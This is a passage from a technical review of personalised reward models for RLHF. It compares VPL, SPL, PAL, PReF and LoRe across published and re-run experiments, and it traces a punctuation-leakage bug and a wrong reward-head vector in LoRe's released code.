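*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a latent vector z, a list of numbers that the model infers. An encoder network processes each of the user's comparisons, combines the results, and outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of z. A decoder network takes a z sampled from this distribution and the embedding of a prompt and response, and returns the reward r(x,y,z). The reward need not be a weighted sum, so z can change it in more complicated ways than a list of weights can.

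Poddar and colleagues train both networks to maximise

average log-probability of the users' choices − γ · KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution for the user and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, the same for everyone. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the encoder for moving a user away from the standard distribution, which discourages it from memorising people, and γ sets the size of the penalty.

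VPL needs no fitting for a new user because the encoder computes the position from the user's comparisons in a single pass. Lee and colleagues timed this step at 0.2 milliseconds, against 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient descent, including PAL. The variance also indicates how uncertain the model is about a user. In simulated navigation tasks, Poddar and colleagues used it to choose informative questions, which halved the number needed. However, the quality of the position depends on what the encoder learned in training. Fitting finds the weights that best explain the user's choices, given the basis functions, whereas the encoder's output may explain them badly, and VPL has no step to correct it.

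In their main language tests, Poddar and colleagues simulated users from the scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. With two users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest, VPL scored 74.7% with GPT-2 as the language model, and the pooled model scored 49.8%. However, the researchers had removed the pairs on which both users agreed, so a pooled model could not be expected to beat guessing. With four types of user, some of whom could agree, the gap was smaller, at 61.5% against 53.5%. The results show that the encoder can tell a few types of user apart when all of those types were in its training data and the questions for each user come from a fixed set of 100.

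### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail without obvious signs. During training, the encoder may start to output the same distribution for every user, so that z carries no information about the user. This failure, called posterior collapse, has long been known in other models of this kind. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report it in preference learning.

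They attribute it to two things. Early in training, z is mostly noise because the encoder has not yet learned to infer a user's preferences from a few long texts. The decoder also receives the prompt and response, and can predict many choices from those alone, so it learns to ignore z. Any information in z then incurs a penalty and brings no benefit. The encoder therefore maps every user to the standard distribution, where the penalty is zero, and the model becomes a pooled reward model.

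Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably across users. Their remedy is swap-guided preference learning (SPL). The table gives the share of active units and the accuracy with two or four types of UltraFeedback users, for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 models.

| Test | Pooled accuracy | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
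|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B model | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Two types, 8B model | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Four types, 3B model | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| Four types, 8B model | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely at all three penalty strengths that Kim and Kim tried. Its accuracy matches the pooled model's, as the explanation predicts. The rows for two types are more surprising, because most units were active and yet VPL was only 0.1 points better than the pooled model. A latent vector can evidently differ between users without helping to predict their choices, so checking for active units does not replace a comparison with the pooled model.

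Collapse, in which the model ignores z, is correct when users do not differ. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL trained on data with a single shared taste performs as well as the pooled model. In the test with four types, collapse was clearly a fault, because SPL gained more than four points from the same data.

### Swapping a user's answers

The remedy starts from a test that reverses every choice in a user's comparisons, creating a fictitious user with opposite tastes. In a collapsed model, the encoder gives both users the same distribution. Kim and Kim found that in a working model, the two means are roughly opposite, μ_swap ≈ −μ, while the variances stay the same.

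SPL makes this pattern part of the training. Its first component is an extra loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η balances the two parts. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction, so an encoder that gives every user the same output can no longer minimise it.

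The second component applies a series of transformations to z so that its distribution can take more complicated shapes than a normal distribution. The transformations also use a summary c of the user's comparisons. SPL splits c into a part that changes sign when the answers are swapped, ½(c − c_swap), and a part that does not, ½(c + c_swap). The first part only shifts z and the second only rescales it, which helps preserve the mirror pattern. The third component gives z more influence on the reward when the evidence about a user is clear. Together, these components add less than 2% to the training time.

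Explicit weights have the mirror property without any extra loss, provided that negative weights are allowed. If weights w best explain a set of choices, then −w best explains the reversed choices. PAL's simplex constraint rules out negative weights, so PAL can represent the reversed user only if some mixture of its prototypes has the opposite tastes. This was the case for the large version of variant B on TL;DR, where some users always preferred the longer summary and others always the shorter one. Factorised rewards can also suffer something like collapse. If training makes all the basis functions nearly identical, weights that sum to one barely change the reward, however much they vary between users.

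Kim and Kim tested SPL only on simulated user types. Their results show that when users clearly differ, an encoder can recover differences that VPL misses. They don't show how much human annotators would gain from SPL.

### What other groups found

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PAL and VPL on Attributes, their dataset of users played by GPT-4o, with the same amount of tuning for each method. With 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%, while their own method, PReF, rose from 77% to 85%. They describe these figures in the text as AUC-ROC, a measure of how well the model separates preferred from rejected responses, but in the table caption as win rates against unpersonalised responses. On either reading, 50% would mean no benefit. VPL's score was well above that after five answers but did not rise between ten and twenty, which suggests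 that the encoder, not the amount of data, had become the limit. PAL's low scores may be partly due to the variant used. Shenfeld and colleagues describe its reward as a distance from the user's point, which matches variant A, the weaker variant on new users in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

Two other groups compared the methods with a pooled model on choices made by people. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, repeated each test with 20 random divisions into seen and unseen users, and Lee and colleagues ran theirs five times. Both groups were testing their own new methods, so they had no particular reason to make PAL and VPL perform as well as possible. The table shows accuracy on unseen users. For TL;DR, the number in brackets is how many comparisons each seen user contributed to training.

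| Test | Pooled model | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 64.0% | 61.4% |
| TL;DR (100), Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| TL;DR (150), Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| TL;DR (100), Lee and colleagues | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.1% |
| TL;DR (150), Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.7% | 60.6% |

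VPL never beats the pooled model here, and PAL beats it by at most 0.6 points, less than the typical variation between runs. On TL;DR with the workers' real choices, PAL's advantage over a method that ignores the user is at most 0.2 points. The underlying network matters far more. Cai and colleagues used embeddings from a large reward model already trained to predict human preferences, while Lee and colleagues trained a small general-purpose language model, and the two pooled models differ by 4 points on PRISM and about 8 on TL;DR.

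Cai and colleagues attribute the poor results of methods like PAL to overfitting, because a new user supplies too few comparisons to fit personal parameters. This seems to be only part of the explanation. In their TL;DR tests, PAL was also about two points behind the pooled model on seen users, who each supplied 100 or 150 comparisons, compared with 50 for each new user. PAL's shared part probably fitted the data less well too. They also write that methods like VPL clearly beat the pooled model on TL;DR, but in their own results VPL scores slightly below it.

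Lee and colleagues attribute VPL's weakness to posterior collapse. Collapse would explain why VPL and the pooled model perform almost equally in Cai and colleagues' results, but so would a lack of individual differences in the data, even with a working encoder. Collapse can't fully explain Lee and colleagues' own results, where VPL scores up to four points below the pooled model, because a collapsed model should do about as well as a pooled one.

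PAL may also rank differently in the two studies because its code differs between them. The implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), for example, replaces the distance to the ideal point with a dot product. The reward then keeps growing as a response moves further in the preferred direction, instead of peaking at the ideal point.

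Lee and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM help show whether PAL and VPL's weak results come from the methods or the data. When each simulated user followed essentially one of the ten reward models, the pooled model scored 90.5% on unseen users, PAL 89.3% and VPL 86.9%. Lee and colleagues' own method reached 95.1%, so users differed in ways that could be learned, but PAL and VPL didn't predict their preferences better than the pooled model. PAL and VPL's results on PRISM and TL;DR are therefore weak evidence that people's preferences in those datasets are too similar, or too inconsistent, for personal weights to help.

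## PReF: learning a new user's weights from about ten questions

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, chooses which comparisons to show a new user, whereas PAL and VPL use whatever comparisons the user has already made. It learns basis functions from many users and estimates a new user's weights, which can be negative, from 10 to 20 answers to selected questions. It then uses the resulting reward to steer a language model as it generates text, without retraining the model. In the original experiments, PReF clearly beat a pooled reward model on simulated users, and human volunteers preferred its responses to those of GPT-4o. But when two other groups reran PReF, it predicted new users' choices less accurately than the pooled model did.

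### Many solutions with the same predictions

The loss for one choice by user u is log(1 + exp(−w_u · d)), where d = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻) is the difference between the basis functions' scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Training has to find both w_u and the network that produces d, but the loss depends only on the product w_u · d, so it is called bilinear. Finding either factor is a convex problem when the other is fixed, but finding both together is not. For example, with a single weight and a single basis function, w = 1 and d = 1 give a product of 1, and so do w = −1 and d = −1. The midpoint between these two good solutions, w = 0 and d = 0, gives each response a 50% probability of being chosen. The loss has zero slope in both w and d there, so gradient descent starting at that point would not move.

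A second difficulty is that the data cannot determine the two factors uniquely. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace the basis functions φ with Rφ, and replace each user's weights w (written as a row) with wR⁻¹. Then

(wR⁻¹)(Rφ) = wφ

so every prediction for every user stays the same. Maya and Tom's example from the introduction shows what this means. Let R be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which replaces concision and warmth with their sum and their difference. Its inverse has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½).

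| | Concision and warmth | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A minus scores of B | (2, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Maya's weights | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Tom's weights | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Maya's reward difference | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4 |
| Tom's reward difference | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.4 |

In the left column Maya and Tom each like both qualities to different degrees. In the right column they agree completely on one quality and have opposite tastes on the other. Both columns describe the same preferences, so no number of comparisons could show which is right. A single weight therefore depends on the choice of basis functions as well as on the person, and Eldagla and colleagues, whose weights can also be negative, interpret only the combined rewards, which R leaves unchanged. The simplex constraint would exclude the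 right column, where Tom has a negative weight, but it doesn't remove all the ambiguity. For example, Maya's and Tom's own rewards could be the two basis functions, with weights of (1, 0) for her and (0, 1) for him.

### A starting point from the table of choices

Shenfeld and colleagues address these difficulties by computing a starting point before training the network. They arrange the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user prefers the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. GPT-4o played the users and judged each pair in both orders. The entry is the average of the two judgments, so it is 0.5 where GPT-4o's choice depended on the order.

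PReF then applies a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to write a table as a sum of layers. Each entry in a layer is the product of a number for the user, a number for the pair, and the layer's strength. The layers are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the sum of the first K is the closest approximation to the table, in squared error, that any K such layers can give. To get starting values, PReF multiplies the users' numbers and the pairs' numbers by the square root of each layer's strength. The scaled user numbers are the first guess at the weights. The network for the basis functions learns to produce the scaled pair numbers from the texts, so it can later score texts that are not in the table.

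This is only a starting point, because the table's entries are not reward differences. A difference of 1 would mean a 73% chance of preferring the first response and a difference of 0 an even chance, whereas an entry of 0 records a definite preference for the second. In the next step, training adjusts the network and all the weights together to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−w_u · d)) + (c/2) · Σ ‖w_u‖²

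The first sum, over choices, is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second, over users, penalises large weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty does not fully determine the scale of the basis functions and weights. If every basis function became ten times larger and every weight ten times smaller, the predictions would stay the same and the penalty would fall to a hundredth of its value. In practice training stops after 500 or 1,000 steps, so the solution probably depends a good deal on where it began. The ablations fit this explanation, since results across ten random seeds varied far more when Shenfeld and colleagues started training from random values instead of the SVD, especially for new users. Leaving out the penalty also increased the variation.

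The SVD can find shared tastes only if several people have judged the same pairs. If every pair has one judge, as in the original PRISM, and blank cells count as zero, then no two users' rows have an entry in the same column, and each layer of the SVD describes one user. The first K layers would cover K people and give everybody else weights of zero. Ignoring the blank cells would not help, because a single layer could then reproduce all the choices while giving every user the same weight. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore needed their synthetic version of PRISM, in which each pair has 50 simulated judges. Even there, the roughly 110,000 simulated choices fill only about 3% of the table, so an approximate form of the SVD is needed to handle the missing entries.

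### Choosing the next question

For a new user the basis functions are fixed, so d is a known list of K numbers for each comparison, and fitting w is an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Before each question, PReF works out which pair of responses it is least sure about. The calculation uses the matrix

H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) · d_i d_iᵀ + c·I

where the sum runs over the questions answered so far, p_i is the model's probability for the answer to question i, and I is the identity matrix. H is the curvature of the loss, and it is large in directions where the answers have already pinned the weights down. The uncertainty about a new pair with score difference d is

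U(d) = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

The first question is random. After each answer, the system refits the weights, calculates U for the available pairs and uses the pair with the highest U for the next question.

Suppose Maya, a new user, has picked A over B, where d = (2, −1). With c = 0.25, the fitted weights are (0.85, −0.43). U is 2.6 for another pair with the same score difference, and 4.5 for a pair where one response is a point more concise and two points warmer than the other, so d = (1, 2). The system asks about this last pair because her first answer gives no information about her preferences in that direction.

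The rule differs from asking about pairs with a predicted chance near 50%. Two almost identical responses also have a predicted chance near 50%, but their d and U are close to zero, and Maya's choice between them would tell the system almost nothing. Given the answers so far, the error in the predicted reward difference is, with high probability, at most U times a constant. The published bound on that constant grows like e^K, which is about 3,000 for eight basis functions, so it gives no useful guarantee about the error for a particular person. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of the questions.

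In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, found a smaller benefit from adaptive questions. Their system, CAPE, asks simulated users directly about criteria such as the level of detail, with up to five questions per task. Most of its advantage came from a model of how preferences go together in the population, and adapting the questions to the answers reduced the number needed by about one more. The two tasks are quite different, but the results may also differ because CAPE starts with expectations about a typical user, while PReF starts with weights of zero and has more to learn from its questions.

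### Tests on simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues held out 20% of the users and, separately, 20% of the response pairs for testing. They learned the basis functions from the remaining users' choices on the remaining pairs. The held-out users then act as new users who answer questions about the training pairs, and the method is tested on their choices on the held-out pairs. On the Attributes dataset, the test set has about 17 users and 20 pairs, and the results are averaged over ten random seeds.

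With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF separated preferred from rejected responses better than the pooled model did, with an AUC-ROC 10–15% higher on both Attributes and the synthetic PRISM. Responses generated with PReF also had a higher win rate against unpersonalised responses than those generated with the pooled reward, by about 10% on PRISM and more than 25% on Attributes.

The pooled model in these tests was PReF with a single basis function and otherwise the same settings. The two had essentially the same network and the same data, so this is the right kind of comparison for judging personal weights. However, Attributes leaves a pooled model very little to learn, because as many simulated users want informal answers as formal ones. The other six attributes are balanced in the same way, so these tastes cancel out across the population. Each of the 14 traits also belongs to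 12 of the 84 users, so the training data almost certainly include people with every trait, and a new user is a new combination of known tastes. Success on Attributes shows that PReF can identify such a combination from a few answers, but not how it would handle a taste that nobody in the training data had.

GPT-4o also made the choices in the PRISM test, based on real participants' profiles. The test therefore measures how well PReF predicts GPT-4o's simulations of 1,500 people, which may be more consistent and more stereotyped than the people themselves.

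The finding that more than six basis functions bring little improvement also comes from this dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the strengths of the SVD's layers level off at about the same number, which would let developers choose K without trying many values. But every new user in this test supplied 40 comparisons. The best K might be higher with more data per user and lower with ten questions, because extra basis functions can represent more kinds of taste but add weights to estimate from the same answers. More training data and larger networks also improved predictions, although network size mattered less as the data grew.

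Individual basis functions have no fixed meaning, so Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted the directions in which the functions' scores varied most across responses. They gave GPT-4 the responses at both ends of each direction and asked what distinguished them. Some of GPT-4's labels, such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, closely matched the traits used to generate the data. This is good evidence that the method can recover tastes built into the simulation.

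### Learned weights against written instructions

A simpler way to personalise a chatbot is to ask users to write instructions for it. Each PRISM participant had written a system prompt, a standing instruction for how a language model should treat them. Responses that followed these prompts won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalised responses. PReF's responses won 76.7% after the simulated user had answered five questions and 80.2% after ten.

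The comparison favored PReF, so the result may overstate the advantage of learned weights. A language model decided which response won, and PReF had learned from a language model's choices on behalf of the same users. PReF could therefore pick up features that such judges tend to choose or associate with a profile, whether or not the participant would care about them. The written instruction contained no information about the judge's choices. A fair test would ask the participants themselves to choose.

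The comparison with VPL and PAL is also hard to interpret, because Shenfeld and colleagues label its figures as AUC-ROC in one place and as win rates in another. If PReF's 83% after ten answers is an AUC-ROC, PReF is good at predicting choices between existing responses. If it is a win rate, the simulated user usually prefers PReF's responses to the default ones, a result that also depends on the language model and the method used to steer it.

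### The study with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on people. They recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers per prompt, and could choose one or neither. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the volunteer's weights. The last 15 used random prompts and compared an answer from GPT-4o with a personalised version of it. The volunteers didn't know that the study had two parts.

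The system learned its basis functions, which capture what people may disagree about, from the simulated users in Attributes. Only the weights came from the volunteers. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they used best-of-N with deliberately varied candidates. They had GPT-4o rewrite its own answer in many styles, each defined by randomly drawn traits, and used the volunteer's fitted reward to pick one version.

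The personalised answers won 67% of the time, counting ties, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. If the 420 test comparisons had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide. This suggests that results varied a lot between volunteers, and the individual results that Shenfeld and colleagues show for 25 participants confirm it. Some people chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the few traits in Attributes may not include anything the second group cares about.

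The interval excludes 50%, so the volunteers preferred the selected answers overall. But the study does not show that personal weights were the reason. A group of young scientists may largely share a taste for, say, concise and confident answers. If so, any volunteer's weights would favour that style, as would a single reward fitted to the whole group. The personalised answers had also been revised an extra time and selected from many candidates, while GPT-4o's original answer had not.

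A control with another user's weights would have tested part of this. In Maya's test comparisons, some answers would be picked with her own weights and others with Tom's. If both won about 67% of the time, the benefit would come from tastes that the volunteers share or from the revision itself. If answers picked with Tom's weights won only 50% of the time, Maya's weights would contain something specific to her. Eldagla and colleagues later used this control when predicting choices on PRISM and Community Alignment. The control isn't sufficient by itself, because Tom's weights come from 15 answers and may be inaccurate or unusual. Maya's weights could beat his and still do no better than the average of all the volunteers' weights. That average is the closest equivalent here to a well-fitted pooled reward, and testing it would have required only one more set of answers.

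### A large gap between seen and unseen users

Lee and colleagues ran PReF on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users have rewards of exactly the form PReF assumes. They trained on 1,000 users with 45 comparisons each, then tested on another 1,000 with nine comparisons each.

| Users' tastes | Pooled model, seen users | PReF, seen users | Pooled model, unseen users | PReF, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
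| Very diverse (α = 0.001) | 90.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 81.1% |
| Moderately diverse (α = 0.01) | 91.1% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 82.4% |
| Nearly uniform (α = 0.1) | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.6% | 90.4% |

PReF's personal weights were about three to four points more accurate than the pooled model on seen users with diverse tastes, but about nine points less accurate on unseen users.

Most of the 13-point gap probably comes from failing to find good weights with nine comparisons, rather than from the basis functions. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models, so around 100 seen users share each new user's tastes. Any of those users' weights should have given about 94% accuracy for the new user.

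One likely reason is that a new user's nine answers mostly reflect preferences all users share, and contain little information about what sets this user apart. Lee and colleagues built each pair from the responses that the user's own reward scored highest and lowest among eight. People with different tastes usually agree about such pairs, so the pooled model already predicts 90% of them correctly and gets fewer than one of a new user's nine wrong on average.

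The penalty makes this worse because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards a typical user's weights. Zero weights give every response the same reward, so PReF has to learn from nine answers what the pooled model learned from 45,000, including that people generally prefer good responses to bad ones. For example, after Maya picked the more concise response, her fitted weights were (0.85, −0.43). With these weights, the model predicts that she will pick the colder of two equally concise responses, although both she and Tom like warmth. If the penalty instead pulled her weights towards the average of (0.5, 0.5) with the same strength, the same single choice would give weights of about (1.22, 0.14), and the model would correctly predict that she prefers the warmer response.

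Other results support this explanation. PAL also fits weights to the nine comparisons, but its weights are non-negative and sum to one, so even a badly placed user gets a mixture of common tastes. Its accuracy was about the same on unseen users (89.3%) as on seen ones (88.8%). *Agentic-Priors* (2026) suggests that the starting point also matters for other kinds of preference. It used language models to guess people's preferences before they had made any choices, on datasets that include choices between modes of travel. These guesses were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed starting point. A model fitted to earlier users' choices did better still, because it estimated the average preferences better. Replacing the language model's guess about how preferences vary around that average changed accuracy by at most two points.

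Lee and colleagues similarly argue that PReF and related methods estimate each new user's weights in isolation and so fail to use patterns that users share. They also found that PReF improved with more comparisons from each new user, which is consistent with a shortage of answers being the problem. Their re-run did not include PReF's method of choosing questions. If 15 chosen questions are as informative as 40 random ones, nine random comparisons are only as informative as three or four chosen ones, so PReF might have done noticeably better if it could choose its questions. The re-run is still a realistic test for systems that have to use comparisons people have already made.

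### PReF on the original PRISM

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran PReF on PRISM with the participants' own choices. They trained on 1,232 people and tested on 139 others, who had made about 14 choices each. PReF scored 74.3%, more than any other personalised method they tried, but the pooled model scored 77.9%. Results varied by two to four points between runs, so the difference between PReF and the pooled model is uncertain. PReF showed no sign of the large advantage it had over the pooled model when GPT-4o made the choices.

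The comparison also depends heavily on how the pooled model computes its reward. The version that scored 77.9% uses the network's state at the last word of the response, while a version that averages a score over all the words reached only 62.1%. PReF would have appeared to gain 12 points from personal weights if it had been compared with the second version.

Rezk and colleagues found a wider gap on TL;DR, where PReF scored 65.3% on new users and the pooled model 73.7%. The preferences there may not be the workers' own. Rezk and colleagues describe them as simple and binary, and they used ten seen and 31 unseen users, the same numbers as in the PAL experiment that replaced the workers' choices with a rule about length. If the labels were also the same, there was only one fact to learn about each person, and PAL scored 87.0%. PReF's accuracy varied by about eight points between runs. Lee and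 colleagues also found PReF unstable on the real PRISM choices, so they left it out of their tests with different numbers of comparisons. Some of that instability may arise because PRISM lacks shared judgments, which leaves the SVD without a useful starting point.

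## LoRe: low-rank reward modelling and the attempts to reproduce its results

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) factorises the reward as PReF does but is simpler to train. It takes embeddings from an existing reward model, learns a linear map from them to K scores, and gives each user K non-negative weights that sum to one. Bose and colleagues presented it at an ICML workshop in 2025. In their experiments, LoRe predicted new users' choices up to ten percentage points more accurately than a pooled reward model. Eldagla and colleagues later found two errors in the released code, one of which let a model recognise the chosen response by its punctuation. When two other groups re-ran LoRe, it did slightly worse than a pooled model on PRISM, slightly better on TL;DR, and about two points worse on PersonalLLM.

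### A linear map on frozen embeddings

The starting point is Skywork-Reward, a pretrained reward model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It turns a prompt and response into an embedding e(x,y) of 4,096 numbers. Bose and colleagues leave this network unchanged and learn only a table A with K rows and 4,096 columns:

φ(x,y) = A · e(x,y)

Each row of A is one basis reward function. Writing a_k for row k, user u's reward is

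r_u(x,y) = (w_u1·a_1 + … + w_uK·a_K) · e(x,y)

The part in brackets is a list of 4,096 numbers that defines a direction in the space of embeddings. Responses whose embeddings lie further along it get a higher reward. Each user has their own direction, which must be a mixture of the K directions that all users share.

To train the model, Bose and colleagues choose A and the seen users' weights together so as to minimise

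Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_u · d))

with w_uk ≥ 0 and w_u1 + … + w_uK = 1 for every user. The second sum runs over user u's n_u comparisons, and d = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻) is again the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Dividing by n_u gives every seen user the same influence, however many comparisons they made. For a new user, A stays fixed and the same loss determines only that user's K weights.

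LoRe's simplex constraint rules out negative weights, but it also fixes the scale of the weights, which PReF leaves undetermined. LoRe has no SVD step, so researchers can train it on PRISM's original choices.

LoRe fits few parameters compared with other methods. With ten basis functions and 1,000 seen users, it fits 50,960, of which 40,960 belong to the shared table. The version of VPL that Bose and colleagues ran on the same embeddings has about 2.4 million.

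With K = 1, each user's only weight must be one, so everyone gets the same reward and LoRe becomes a pooled model. Bose and colleagues describe K = 1 as the pooled baseline in the instructions published with their code. As in PReF's tests, the two models therefore differ almost only in the personal weights. LoRe has a small advantage because its developers chose K by trying values from 2 to 50 on validation data, and the pooled model has no corresponding setting to tune.

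### The published results

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets and averaged each result over 20 random splits of the data. For PersonalLLM, they simulated 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with nine each. For TL;DR, they used 20 seen workers with 100 or 150 training comparisons each and 20 unseen workers with 50 each. For PRISM, they used 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with fewer than four comparisons per person on average.

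| Test | Base reward model, unseen users | Pooled model, unseen users | LoRe, seen users | LoRe, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 76.1% | 86.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 77.8% | 87.2% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 83.7% | 93.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 57.3% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
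| PRISM | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

On PersonalLLM, LoRe's lead over the pooled model falls from 6.9 points to 3.0 as the simulated users become more alike, as expected if the weights capture real differences between users. LoRe also performs almost as well for new users as for seen ones, so nine comparisons seem to be enough to estimate a new user's weights. However, these simulated users have exactly the structure that LoRe assumes.

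Some differences in the table are too small to interpret, because gaps of about two points can evidently arise without any personalisation. The base reward model scores responses the same way for every user, and a random division should make seen and unseen users equally easy to predict. But its accuracy was 58.8% on PRISM's seen users and 57.3% on the unseen ones, and 78.4% and 76.1% respectively in the most diverse PersonalLLM setting.

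The PRISM result is far outside that range and the hardest to explain. PRISM is the only one of the three tests with many real people, and it has the least data per person. Bose and colleagues also ran PAL and VPL, which scored 59.0% and 58.2% on the same unseen users, both below the pooled model.

The PRISM training data could reveal little about individuals. The 643 seen users made about 2,470 training comparisons in total, while a single direction has 4,096 adjustable values. With fewer comparisons than values, one direction can almost always rank every training comparison correctly. A pooled model could therefore fit all the training choices, including those that reflect personal taste, so the loss does little to determine which choices are explained by shared preferences and which by per-user weights. The same is true of TL;DR, with 2,000 or 3,000 training comparisons, but not of PersonalLLM,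 which has 45,000. Even a perfect fit to the training choices doesn't show that a model has learned preferences. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe ranked 99.5% of training comparisons correctly but only 61% of held-out ones.

### Punctuation that gave away the answer

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code as a baseline for their own method. It reached about 98% held-out accuracy on their data, far above any plausible ceiling for predicting human choices. They traced this result to the way the code prepares the text.

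The code stores the chosen response as text but the rejected response as a list. When it inserts both into the format that the reward model expects, the list's square brackets and quotation marks stay in the rejected response. For example, if Maya prefers "Try a short walk" to "That sounds hard", the reward model receives the first sentence as written but the second as ['That sounds hard'].

Since this happens in every pair, a model only has to learn that brackets mean "rejected". If a basis function subtracts five points for brackets, a rejected response that would otherwise have scored two points higher loses by three, and the model predicts Maya's choice with a probability of 0.95. This shortcut works equally well for Tom and for people whose choices the model has never seen. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem, because the test pairs contain the same punctuation.

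The error also made the per-user weights ineffective. Each basis function reduces the loss most by detecting brackets, so all of them converged on the same direction, as Eldagla and colleagues found.

To correct the error, they formatted both responses the same way. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns, because these had no rejected response and the code had embedded an empty pair of brackets instead. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model, and the basis functions no longer converged.

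### The wrong vector for the reward head

The second error concerns the base reward model. This type of model has a large network that produces the embedding and a small final layer, the reward head, that turns the embedding into a reward. The head is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a direction, like each row of A.

The released code tries to extract this list, but it loads the model with software that is meant only for the large network and discards the reward head. The code then takes the last linear layer it can find, a matrix inside the network's final block, and uses one of its columns as the reward direction. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this column is not a reward direction.

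Because of this mistake, any accuracy that the code gives for the base reward model is the accuracy of an internal column. The code also has an optional penalty, absent from the published objective, that pulls the basis functions towards the supposed reward head. With the wrong vector, it pulls them towards something with no known connection to preferences. Eldagla and colleagues loaded the real head and set the penalty's strength to zero, which makes the code's objective match the published one.

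The published accuracies for the base reward model look low. Bose and colleagues give 57.3% on TL;DR's unseen users, while Cai and colleagues measured 62.6% for the first version of Skywork-Reward. On PRISM, the figures are 57.3% and 59.5%. The wrong vector might explain the gap, but this is hard to reconcile with the 76% to 84% published for PersonalLLM, because an arbitrary vector would usually score near 50%. The error mainly affects how much LoRe appears to improve on the base reward model. It affects the comparison with the pooled model only if the penalty was switched on.

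### What the errors do not explain

Eldagla and colleagues corresponded privately with Bose and colleagues, and attribute the gap between the published accuracies and their own to the preprocessing error. This explanation is probably partly right, because it comes from the people who ran the original experiments, but it does not account for the published numbers.

The released code gives about 98%, but the published accuracy on PRISM is 71.0%, so the data or code behind the paper must have differed from what Eldagla and colleagues ran. Perhaps only some of the pairs contained the telltale punctuation. A model that got 98% of those pairs right and 61% of the others would score 71% overall if about a quarter of the pairs contained it.

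The error can explain why LoRe's accuracy was too high, but not why LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points. Detecting brackets takes only one direction, so a pooled model could learn to do it as easily as LoRe. Both should have scored about 98% if the punctuation was in every pair, or about 71% if it was in a quarter of them, but the published pooled model scored 61.0%. The error could explain this gap only if the two models were trained on differently prepared data or one of them failed to learn the pattern.

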